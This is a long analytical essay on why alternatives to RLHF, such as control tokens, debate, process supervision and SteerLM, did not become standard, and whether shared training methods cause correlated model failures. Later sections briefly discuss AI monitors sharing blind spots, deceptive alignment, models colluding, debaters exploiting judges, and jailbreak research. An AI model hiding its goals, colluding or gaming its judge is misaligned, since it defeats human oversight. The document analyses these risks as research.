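*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) continued the series with human preferences covering more tasks and languages. Training Llama 3.3 70B with its reward model and a form of REINFORCE raised the Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3 to test variants of DPO rather than SteerLM. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) returned to adjustable attributes, using HelpSteer2's five ratings as targets for a method that needs only a few examples in the prompt.

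### Sliders or plain language?

A system prompt is a written instruction that a developer places before the user's conversation. The developer can use it to request a short, funny answer in ordinary words, or something nobody rated in advance, such as "explain this to a nurse who has never used a spreadsheet". Adding an attribute to SteerLM, by contrast, requires collecting ratings and training again. NVIDIA itself advises developers to try prompting first when a model doesn't follow a format, and then fine-tuning.

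Many of SteerLM's attributes also have only one sensible setting. Almost everyone wants the most correct and helpful answer, and most companies want the least toxic one. Those scores are useful for learning from mixed data, but they give the user little to choose. The attributes aren't independent either. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so few answers score high on one and low on the other. The remaining attributes are humour, creativity, complexity and verbosity, which users can easily ask for in a prompt.

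Some sliders worked better than others. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level by only about 0.6 of a school year. Raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 on 100 provocative prompts steadily increased an automatic toxicity score from 0.063 to 0.104, which is still low. At a humour setting of 6 or less, the model said it didn't know any jokes when asked to tell one. Neither NVIDIA team compared these changes with the effect of a written request to the same model.

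Numbers have some advantages over words. A program can set them without composing a sentence, and a developer can check the result with the same reward model that labelled the training data. Numbers also make it easy to generate varied text in bulk, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2. But what a number means depends on the dataset. HelpSteer2's responses were about three times as long as HelpSteer's, and Wang and colleagues had to lower the default verbosity from 4 to 2 to get good answers.

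A stronger argument for sliders is that an application can restrict access to them. Dong and colleagues worried that users might turn up toxicity or violence, and suggested letting most users change only some of the attributes. The application can set the other scores itself. However, as with any ordinary control token, a user may be able to override those scores with a written request.

Trained controls may also be more reliable than instructions. In the MOSAIC experiments on refusals, learned tokens worked much better than written rules, especially when several rules applied at once. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and a narrow task, so a leading model might follow written rules well enough to remove the difference. The sliders that companies still offer, such as reasoning-effort settings, control the amount of computation, which is harder to specify in words than tone.

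## Why these methods did not become standard

RLHF became standard even though other ways of using human judgement were cheaper or easier to run. Any given alternative may have worked less well, cost more, or arrived after developers had built their systems around RLHF. It may have solved a problem that developers did not yet have, or improved something that nobody was measuring. Some alternatives may also be in use under other names.

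### Head-to-head results

Researchers have rarely compared any of the five methods with well-tuned RLHF, and the clearest test covers only control tokens. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which already had basic supervised fine-tuning, on comparisons of its own answers. Other language models replaced human raters both for these comparisons and for the final evaluation, which compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

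| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% |
| DPO | 46.8% |
| None, but a reward model picks the best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% |
| None | 36.7% |
| Quark | 35.6% |
| "Preferred" and "rejected" labels | 32.4% |

Training with the labels seems to have produced a slightly worse model than training without feedback. When people supplied the comparisons and judged the answers, PPO had a win rate of 55.1% and the supervised model 44.3%. Dubois and colleagues did not repeat the Quark and label tests with people because both methods had done badly in development.

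A label of this kind can't teach much even if the model learns it perfectly. If raters compare random pairs of answers and never tie, the model's output under the "preferred" label becomes

$$p(y \mid x, \text{preferred}) = 2\,p(y \mid x)\,\Pr(y \text{ beats a random answer to } x)$$

A model given the control token for preferred answers learns to imitate the better answer in a random pair, which beats a third random answer two-thirds of the time. Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the simulated choices to mimic human inconsistency, which lowers the figure to 58%. PPO doesn't have this limit because it can keep sampling and improving.

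The test disadvantaged the alternatives in two other ways. Its version of Quark trained only on the top-scoring group, without the lower-scoring text, labelled as such, that had kept the original version's output fluent. PPO also more than doubled the average length of the answers, and both the human and the simulated raters preferred longer answers.

In a test at NVIDIA, fine-tuning on scored answers worked about as well as PPO and used less computing power. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, used a reward model to score about 100,000 existing answers and put each score in the prompt as a number. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the result, then prompted it with a score of 5, although most of the training answers scored between −2.5 and 2.5. GPT-4 gave its answers an average of 7.06 out of 10, compared with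 7.02 for PPO and 6.45 for supervised fine-tuning. Human reviewers also ranked the scored fine-tuning and PPO about equal, though they did not check whether the answers were true. PPO ran on twelve eight-GPU machines and the scored fine-tuning on four. By the team's estimate, methods like theirs needed about 9% of PPO's computing resources.

The two results may be compatible. Hu and colleagues' answers came from several datasets of uneven quality, so the high-scoring answers were clearly better, whereas both answers in each AlpacaFarm pair came from the same model. But neither study shows control tokens beating PPO, and a developer with a working RLHF pipeline would want that evidence before switching.

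SteerLM 2.0 also performed about as well as DPO and PPO in NVIDIA's tests at 70 billion parameters. Process supervision had an advantage in choosing among finished answers, but it added little once a program could check those answers during training. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes reward models that could score individual steps after learning only from whole solutions, eight for each of 33,000 mathematics problems. Adding step-level data did not improve them further.

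Nobody has published a comparison of debate or pretraining with human feedback against well-tuned RLHF in a general assistant. Developers may have thought this comparison unnecessary for pretraining with human feedback because fine-tuning could already reduce toxic output. Meta's fine-tuning cut the largest *Llama 2* model's share of toxic output from 24.6% to 0.01% on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark. That score doesn't show how the model holds up under deliberate attacks or after further fine-tuning, where the case for early feedback is stronger.

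### Cost and the speed of revision

The amount of computation required is a better explanation for why pretraining with human feedback did not become standard. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while reinforcement learning for the InstructGPT model of the same size took 60. OpenAI could have repeated the reinforcement learning about 60 times with the computation used for one pretraining run.

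Developers need to repeat post-training because they find many faults only by reading what a model writes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new human comparisons. In the early rounds, Meta noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and changed the data. If Meta had put its idea of a good answer into the pretraining labels, it would have had to correct these faults in its next model or patch them in post-training anyway.

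Even small pretraining experiments take a lot of computation. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Training Llama 3's largest model took about 1,700 times as much computation as training one of these, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

Still, developers do experiment with pretraining data. Meta trained small models on different data mixtures to predict how a large model would perform. To judge a new dataset, it took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining it on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new data. Meta could have tested control tokens in the same way. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that labelling the text with a reward model takes little compute compared with pretraining. Tice and colleagues also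 got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them only in the last tenth of training. High costs probably delayed these methods, but they don't rule them out.

Process supervision takes a lot of labour. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls collecting step labels at scale "prohibitively expensive". Debate also makes training more expensive and less stable. But cost can't explain why control tokens and SteerLM stayed niche, because both were cheaper than PPO.

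### Reasons that developers gave

Many of the Meta researchers working on *Llama 2* at first preferred supervised examples, which give the model more to learn from, and thought of reinforcement learning as unstable. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning proved highly effective for the money and time it took. A model that only imitates people can't write better than the best of them. People agree more when they only have to compare two answers, so the reward model quickly learns to mark down the worst ones.

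This reasoning favours comparisons over demonstrations, but it does not count equally against all five alternatives. In debate, a judge also chooses between two sides. A control token can record the result of a comparison, as Chain of Hindsight showed. SteerLM needed absolute ratings, which were harder to collect well than its inventors had hoped.

A year later, Meta replaced PPO with DPO for Llama 3. DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions such as word limits. Meta also named "managing complexity" as one of its three priorities and described reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale.

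*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) made a more controlled comparison by training with PPO and DPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower on average, though the team had not tuned its reward model and thought PPO might do better with more work. PPO also took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time.

None of this shows that these developers tested the five alternatives and rejected them. Lambert and colleagues report that they tried and dropped two other methods, a version of DPO that samples fresh answers during training and rejection sampling, which trains on the best of many answers. DeepSeek's account of its failure with process reward models is unusual because it concerns one of the five.

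### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

A method can also become standard because it came first. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose method A is worth 10 points to a laboratory and method B is worth 12, and each gains a point for every laboratory already using it. If three laboratories happen to choose A, it is worth 13 to the fourth, while B is still worth 12, so the fourth chooses A too. Each further adopter widens the gap, even though the laboratories would all be better off if they had all chosen B. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already pointed out that the outcome can be inefficient even when every choice is rational.

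The encyclopedia article *path dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge becomes more useful to a railway as more of its neighbours adopt it. RLHF has similar advantages, because public comparison datasets, training software and experienced engineers make the next RLHF project easier.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, applied a related idea to AI research. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better. Her main example is deep neural networks, for which researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s. Ordinary processors handled the calculations badly, and the networks succeeded only after researchers repurposed graphics chips built for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores for an experiment in recognising cats. A year later, another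 team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The hardware lottery, however, should have favoured control tokens over PPO in 2022. Control tokens use ordinary next-token training, which every developer could already run at scale. PPO was harder to run because it alternates between generating answers and updating weights, and it keeps four large models running at once. In the NVIDIA system that Hu and colleagues used, these models were separate modules that sent each other messages over a network. Developers accepted these difficulties and built better tools. *LlamaRL* (2025), for example, presents a framework designed for reinforcement learning on very large models.

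Those tools can't explain why RLHF originally became standard, though they may well put newer methods at a disadvantage now. A simpler reason is that its early results were very good. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF improved a model for users more than making it 100 times larger did. Hooker herself acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared with different hardware, and it is similarly hard to know how these alternatives would have fared with different tools.

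### How DPO and RLVR got in

Lock-in was probably not strong enough to exclude newcomers, since DPO and RLVR both succeeded. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, having tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Fourteen months later, Meta reported using it on a model with 405 billion parameters. By November 2024, according to Lambert and colleagues, most of the popular models with open recipes for preference tuning used DPO.

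DPO was easy to adopt because it has the same objective as RLHF and learns from the same comparisons. A developer could download an existing preference dataset, change the loss function and have a result within hours. Meta was able to keep its reward model while adopting DPO, and used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning.

RLVR fit into the existing RLHF pipeline just as easily. Lambert and colleagues kept PPO and the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty. They replaced the reward model's score with 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. About half of their 30,000 prompts came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which already had answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to removing the reward-model stage and the cost of collecting preferences.

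At 405 billion parameters, 25 training steps raised the MATH score by more than 5 points. The team stopped after 75 steps because it ran short of computing power. By then, the MATH score had risen from 59.9% to 67.3%, and the average over all the team's benchmarks had risen by about one point.

Both methods reused existing data, raised scores that developers were watching and took little effort to try. Two successes are a small sample, but some failures help show which of these features mattered most. SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, was just as easy to install. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, its best score was 52.9, below the 55.7 of the model they started from. They chose DPO, whose best version reached 57.3. Their online version of DPO also fitted the existing pipeline, but they dropped it because it did little or nothing for GSM8K scores and lowered MATH scores.

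Being easy to adopt was not enough without a visible gain. Control tokens and SteerLM, for example, were easy to try but did not clearly improve on what developers already had. Developers adopted RLHF even though it required a difficult new pipeline, because its gains in 2022 were large enough to justify the work.

A weaker form of lock-in is still plausible. DPO and RLVR both kept RLHF's basic objective, and so did NVIDIA when it later chose another algorithm. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA says it used a version of REINFORCE because earlier work had found it substantially better than PPO and DPO with similar reward models. Developers replaced the algorithm several times in three years but kept collecting comparisons and maximising a reward.

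### What leaderboards rewarded

On Chatbot Arena, one of the most popular rankings of language models, users see two anonymous answers and vote for the more helpful one. The ranking has used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into scores, just as RLHF uses it to fit a reward model. Training on comparisons therefore optimizes a model for something very close to what Chatbot Arena measures. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular there.

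Developers cared about the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning 64% of comparisons against an otherwise equal opponent.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of benchmark tasks can change which machine-learning method looks best. Preference leaderboards such as Arena don't measure the main benefits claimed for several of the five methods, such as resistance to attack or a judge that stays reliable through a long training run. But the methods' drawbacks do show up in benchmark scores. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining, average capability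 scores fell by two to four points. That is more than the one-point average gain from the whole RLVR stage of the largest Tülu 3 model, although the models and tests were different.

RLVR benefited from the same bias. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects that include overconfidence, less willingness to decline to answer and weaker instruction-following. RLVR spread anyway because its gains showed up on mathematics and coding benchmarks and many of its side effects did not. Those benchmarks are not preference leaderboards, so the Arena can't be the whole explanation. A lack of benchmark scores doesn't explain why SteerLM stayed niche either, because NVIDIA promoted it with them from the start.

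### Answers that people could still judge

Debate is meant for answers that people can't judge unaided, and developers were not collecting many of those. In the human comparisons Meta used for Llama 3, responses averaged 284 tokens, or roughly 200 words. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, 7% were about code and 6% involved reasoning or tools. An ordinary rater can read 200 words and form an opinion, even if other raters often disagree.

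Where raters struggled, developers often had an easier remedy than debate. Meta ran its models' code against tests and had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade it. In mathematics, developers compared answers with a key. These checks removed much of the need for process supervision, because most research on it was in mathematics, where programs could verify the results.

If lack of need held debate back, developers should become more interested in it as models take on longer tasks with no known answers to check against and raters struggle to judge the results. Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment fits that prediction, but one research project is weak evidence of a trend.

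Few users needed SteerLM's attribute controls, since they could ask for a shorter or funnier answer in words. Meta also used written instructions to control style in later rounds of Llama 3's post-training. It wrote system prompts asking for a particular tone, style or format, sampled answers under them and trained on the best ones.

### Methods under other names

Parts of several methods have survived. Google has listed conditional pretraining among its safety methods, Anthropic adds documents about its principles before post-training, and reasoning-effort settings work much like control tokens. SteerLM's ratings were used in reward models. Meta's raters for Llama 3 recorded how strongly they preferred an answer on a four-level scale, and could edit the better one. This gave Meta some of the extra information that SteerLM's ratings were meant to provide, without changing the basic method.

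This explanation applies only where the resemblance is close. If every loose resemblance counted as adoption, no method could be called neglected. PRIME, for example, rewards intermediate steps as process supervision does, but without the human judgement of reasoning that was the original point.

Secrecy also makes it harder to know whether labs use these methods. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining dataset, complains that Google reported using control tokens against toxicity in PaLM 2 but gave too little detail about how. If Google had left out that one passage, outsiders would have had no reason to think it used control tokens.

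### Weighing the explanations

Each entry in the table is a judgment of how far an explanation accounts for a method's position, with the confidence in brackets. "Main" marks the best single explanation, and a dash means the explanation has little relevance.

| | No clear gain over standard methods | Cost or slow revision | Lock-in | Gains that leaderboards miss | Little need at the time | Absorbed or unpublished |
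|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Main (medium) | No (high) | Partly (low) | – | – | Partly (high) |
| Debate | Unknown | Partly (medium) | Partly (low) | Partly (low) | Main (medium) | No sign of it (low) |
| Process supervision | Main, as a training reward (medium) | Partly (high) | No (medium) | Partly (low) | Partly (medium) | Partly (medium) |
| Pretraining with human feedback | Unknown | Main (medium) | Partly (low) | Partly (medium) | Partly (low) | Partly (high) |
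| SteerLM | Main (medium) | No (high) | Partly (low) | – | Partly (medium) | Partly, through its data (high) |

Only the conclusion about SteerLM's results rests on a direct, published comparison at large scale, and the methods in that comparison were trained on different data. The evidence on control tokens comes from two 2023 experiments, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which disagree. DeepSeek tried process reward models on a leading model but published no measurements, so the controlled evidence on training with them comes from much smaller models.

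Korbak and colleagues tested pretraining with human feedback only on very small models and did not compare it with reinforcement learning. Cost appears to be the main reason the method did not become standard, but this is an inference from the well-documented difference in price, not a reason given by a developer. Google DeepMind compared debate with RLAIF and RLVR, but only on mathematics.

The only evidence that no leading developer trains its products by debate, or still uses human step labels, is the absence of published use. This evidence is weak because developers disclose so little about their training. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues checked the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena and found that none had public post-training data.

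## Whether the neglect of these methods cost useful variety

When most developers train their models in much the same way, they may lose variety in research methods, in what models write and in how models fail. Developers who understand other methods well enough to use them can switch if the standard one stops working. Variety in writing matters to people who want a range of ideas. Variety in failures matters most for safety, because a flaw in a shared method could appear in every developer's systems at once.

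### When shared failures are worse

Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together, usually because they share a cause. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of a serious alignment failure. In the last row of the table, one developer has switched from the shared method to an unrelated one that fails 20% of the time.

| | At least one fails | All five fail | Average number of failures |
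|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| One shared cause | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Four share a cause, one is independent | 28% | 2% | 0.6 |

The figures for independent failures are 1 − 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵. In the last row they are 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.2.

The fifth developer's decision to switch methods cuts the chance that all five fail from 10% to 2%, but nearly triples the chance that at least one fails. The trade-off remains even if the new method is safer than the old one. If the new method has a 5% failure rate, the chance that all five fail drops to 0.5%, but the chance that at least one fails still rises to 14.5%.

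Variety therefore helps if sound systems can contain a failed one, for example by detecting its attacks and repairing the damage, but hurts if a single failure is enough for catastrophe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives reasons to worry about single failures. An AI that can copy itself could spread one failure to many other systems, and even a rare failure becomes likely with enough uses. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing per use, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63%.

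Containment is easier to picture inside one company, where one AI model often monitors another. If the working model misbehaves on 10% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour at random, 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If the monitor has the same blind spots as the working model, that could rise to as much as 10%. Variety has no obvious downside here, because the monitor's failure does no harm unless the working model also fails.

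To measure how far failures coincide, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would give:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times \Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

The ratio is 1 for the independent developers in the table, 10,000 for those with one shared cause, and 1,000 after one of them leaves.

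A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that systems share a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models never fail on the easy half of a test and each fail 20% of the time on the hard half. Each fails on 10% of the questions overall, so if their failures were independent across the whole test, they would fail together on 1%. They fail together on 2%, a ratio of 2. This problem affects most of the evidence on whether language models make similar mistakes.

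### What monoculture theory adds

A single pathogen can destroy a monoculture, a field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same list to both.

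For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, two good and one bad. A firm's own staff rank the bad candidate first 10% of the time and second 30% of the time. A vendor's algorithm is more accurate, ranking the bad candidate first 5% of the time and second 28% of the time. If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the bad candidate 33% of the time. If both use their own staff, the first firm to choose hires the bad candidate 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second firm chooses between one good and one bad candidate, and picks the bad one 25% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the bad candidate 32.5% of the time, slightly less often than when both use the more accurate algorithm. Yet each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other firm does.

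The harm arises because the second firm gets the runner-up on the first firm's list instead of choosing from an independent ranking. AI developers don't take turns choosing from a list, so the theorem doesn't establish whether sharing RLHF is harmful. It also doesn't show that the loss in hiring is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related class of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

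Here too, the best choice for each member of a group can be worse for the group. In the table of developers, a developer that leaves the shared method doubles its own risk of failure, while everyone benefits from the lower chance that all five fail. A company would have little reason to leave on its own.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share parts fail together. They trained small classifiers on credit and census data, using either the same training examples or different samples from the same source. Classifiers trained on the same examples generally failed on the same people more often, though accuracy was about the same in both groups.

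Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. In one test, the team built classifiers to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the team's expectations, classifiers built on a shared pretrained model failed together less than classifiers trained from scratch. With the shared model, training only a final layer produced more joint failures than adjusting the whole network. These systems were much simpler than chatbots, but the result is a reason to think that changing the post-training method could change which failures coincide.

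### Evidence that language models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on HuggingFace's, both of which use multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The figures for HuggingFace were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

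Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Some wrong options on a good test are more plausible than others, so two models could choose the same one without sharing any training. And where the answer key is mistaken, accurate models will agree on an answer that the test counts as wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers hiring for the same job. Each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so their shared low rankings may have been correct. Still, even with many different models in use, applicants had far fewer separate chances than the number of employers suggests.

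*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after adjusting for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement above that level suggests they are alike. The measure also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

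The same study found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge still tended to score higher after the team adjusted for accuracy. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge or monitor is independent just because another company made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

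Programming provides a more practical test. Knight and Leveson's experiment tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They found many shared failures. Mixing models helped, but the failures were still far from independent.

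Forecasting is weaker evidence than it appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Because every model's forecasts are compared with the same outcomes, some of this correlation is automatic. Two forecasters who had never influenced each other, one always saying 50% and the other always saying 60%, would have perfectly correlated errors.

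### Similar writing

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similarly models write, which is a separate question from whether they fail in similar ways. The study gave more than 70 models open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random. Individual models also repeated themselves. On 79% of requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

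Much of that similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Some real sameness remained, since similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in Jiang and colleagues' data as among answers with different ideas. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People have made that comparison for thousands of years, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to set against the models'. But Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that found models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

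This sameness may be bad for users who want new ideas, but it is weak evidence about safety. Two models that both compare time to a river haven't failed, and two models can give very different answers and both be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request made answers more varied by several measures, although it didn't clearly increase the number of ideas. Getting more variety of this kind may not require a different training method.

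### How much comes from post-training?

Replacing RLHF would do little for variety if models resemble one another mostly because they were trained on the same internet data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* names shared data, RLHF and similar architectures as possible causes but doesn't separate their effects. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that this trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes. They also found that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model differ from others.

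In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested four open models after each stage of post-training to find when a model's answers become alike. Answers to most open-ended requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more similar.

The team then tested models that had only been pretrained. When asked to complete a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 8B gave varied answers. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, it compared time to a river 87% of the time. Under the same conditions, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 instead compared time to a thief, 85% and 76% of the time respectively.

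Fine-tuning could strengthen these habits more easily than it could create new ones. After training on one example that compared time to a sandwich, Llama was still more likely to compare time to a river. Changing its answer took five to seven copies of the example. The evidence is mostly about metaphors and small models, but it suggests that replacing only the RLHF stage would leave much of the sameness. Pretraining with human feedback could act before that stage.

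*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on safety failures. The researchers gave 150 models, each with about a billion parameters, the same safety training, then tested them on prompts designed to get past their refusals. The table shows how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts succeeded, after correcting for random variation in their answers.

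| What the two models shared, besides safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which prompts succeeded much more than changing the data did. Developers that each pretrain their own model therefore already get some variety in failures, even if their post-training is identical. The models still had a lot in common, partly because some prompts worked better than others on all of them.

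The type of data hardly affected which prompts succeeded, so adding labels to the data, as pretraining with human feedback does, might not either. The type of data did explain about half of the variation in how often models failed, though with a wide margin of error. A method could therefore make models safer overall without giving them different weaknesses.

Chang and colleagues used different safety data for some models and found the same pattern, but they trained all the models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The high correlation in the first row therefore can't show what would happen if one copy were trained with debate or control tokens instead.

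Post-training also introduces failures. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found unintended behaviour in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, such as rejecting a true fact because of the question's format. They attribute many of these failures to accidental patterns in the post-training data. If a dataset pairs a certain format with false claims, a model may learn to reject anything in that format. Models from developers that use the same method but collect their own data should have different quirks, while models trained with different methods on the same dataset could share them.

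Some effects are probably more general. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that post-training makes wrong answers more confident. A base model's answers tend to vary when it is unsure, so asking the same question several times helps to reveal errors. A measure based on that variation scored 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned models at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If post-training has this effect at every company, all of their models have lost this way of revealing errors.

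### Comparing methods by their weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask which safety methods would fail under the same conditions. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and disaster requires all of them to fail, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent. If they always fail together, it stays at 10%. Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them:

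- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the method's cost.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to hide their real goals, which is called deceptive alignment.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

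Dung and Mai conclude that RLHF has five of the seven weaknesses they consider, all except cost and collusion. RLAIF has the same five and is also vulnerable to collusion, since the model giving feedback might cooperate with the model being trained. Debate shares four of RLHF's five weaknesses. The exception is deceptive alignment, which Dung and Mai think debate could expose. But the two debaters might collude, and Dung and Mai are unsure whether developers would accept the cost of debate.

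Debate's advantage here is uncertain. Dung and Mai base it on formal results about honest debaters, which depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Google DeepMind's debaters learned to exploit their judge. A model could also argue honestly throughout training but behave differently afterwards, which is the last weakness on the list. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. Two methods that share four of the five weaknesses won't necessarily fail together 80% of the time, because some of the conditions may be much more likely than others.

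### Would the niche methods fail differently?

Dung and Mai assess only one of the five niche methods, debate. The other four can be compared with RLHF by where their judgements come from, when those judgements affect the model, and what training optimises.

| Method | Source of judgement | When it acts | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Reward model | Post-training | Raise the score |
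| Control tokens | Rater, classifier or reward model | Any stage | Predict labelled text |
| Debate | Human or AI judge | Post-training | Win against an opponent |
| Process supervision | Model that scores each step | Post-training | Write steps that score well |
| Pretraining with human feedback | Usually a classifier | Pretraining | Predict text, usually labelled |
| SteerLM | Model that predicts ratings | Post-training | Predict rated responses |

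Nearly all of these methods depend on a learned judge, so they could share its mistakes. But the effect of a mistake depends on how training uses the judge. Suppose all of a model's responses would be labelled "good", but 1% are flawed and the reward model scores those two points above the rest. Conditional training on all of these responses would produce flawed ones about 1% of the time. RLHF with β at 0.25 would multiply their odds by *e*⁸, or about 3,000, so at the optimum they would make up 97% of the output. Real runs stop well before that point, but RLHF still pushes a model towards the judge's mistakes, while training on fixed text mostly reproduces them about as often as they appear in the text.

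The original SteerLM gets the same protection because most of its training also uses fixed text. In other respects, it would probably fail much as RLHF does. For example, raters' preference for long answers could influence both. Versions that repeatedly generate and score new answers, such as Quark and SteerLM 2.0, give up some of the protection for better results. Control tokens also have their own weakness, because text in a prompt can override them.

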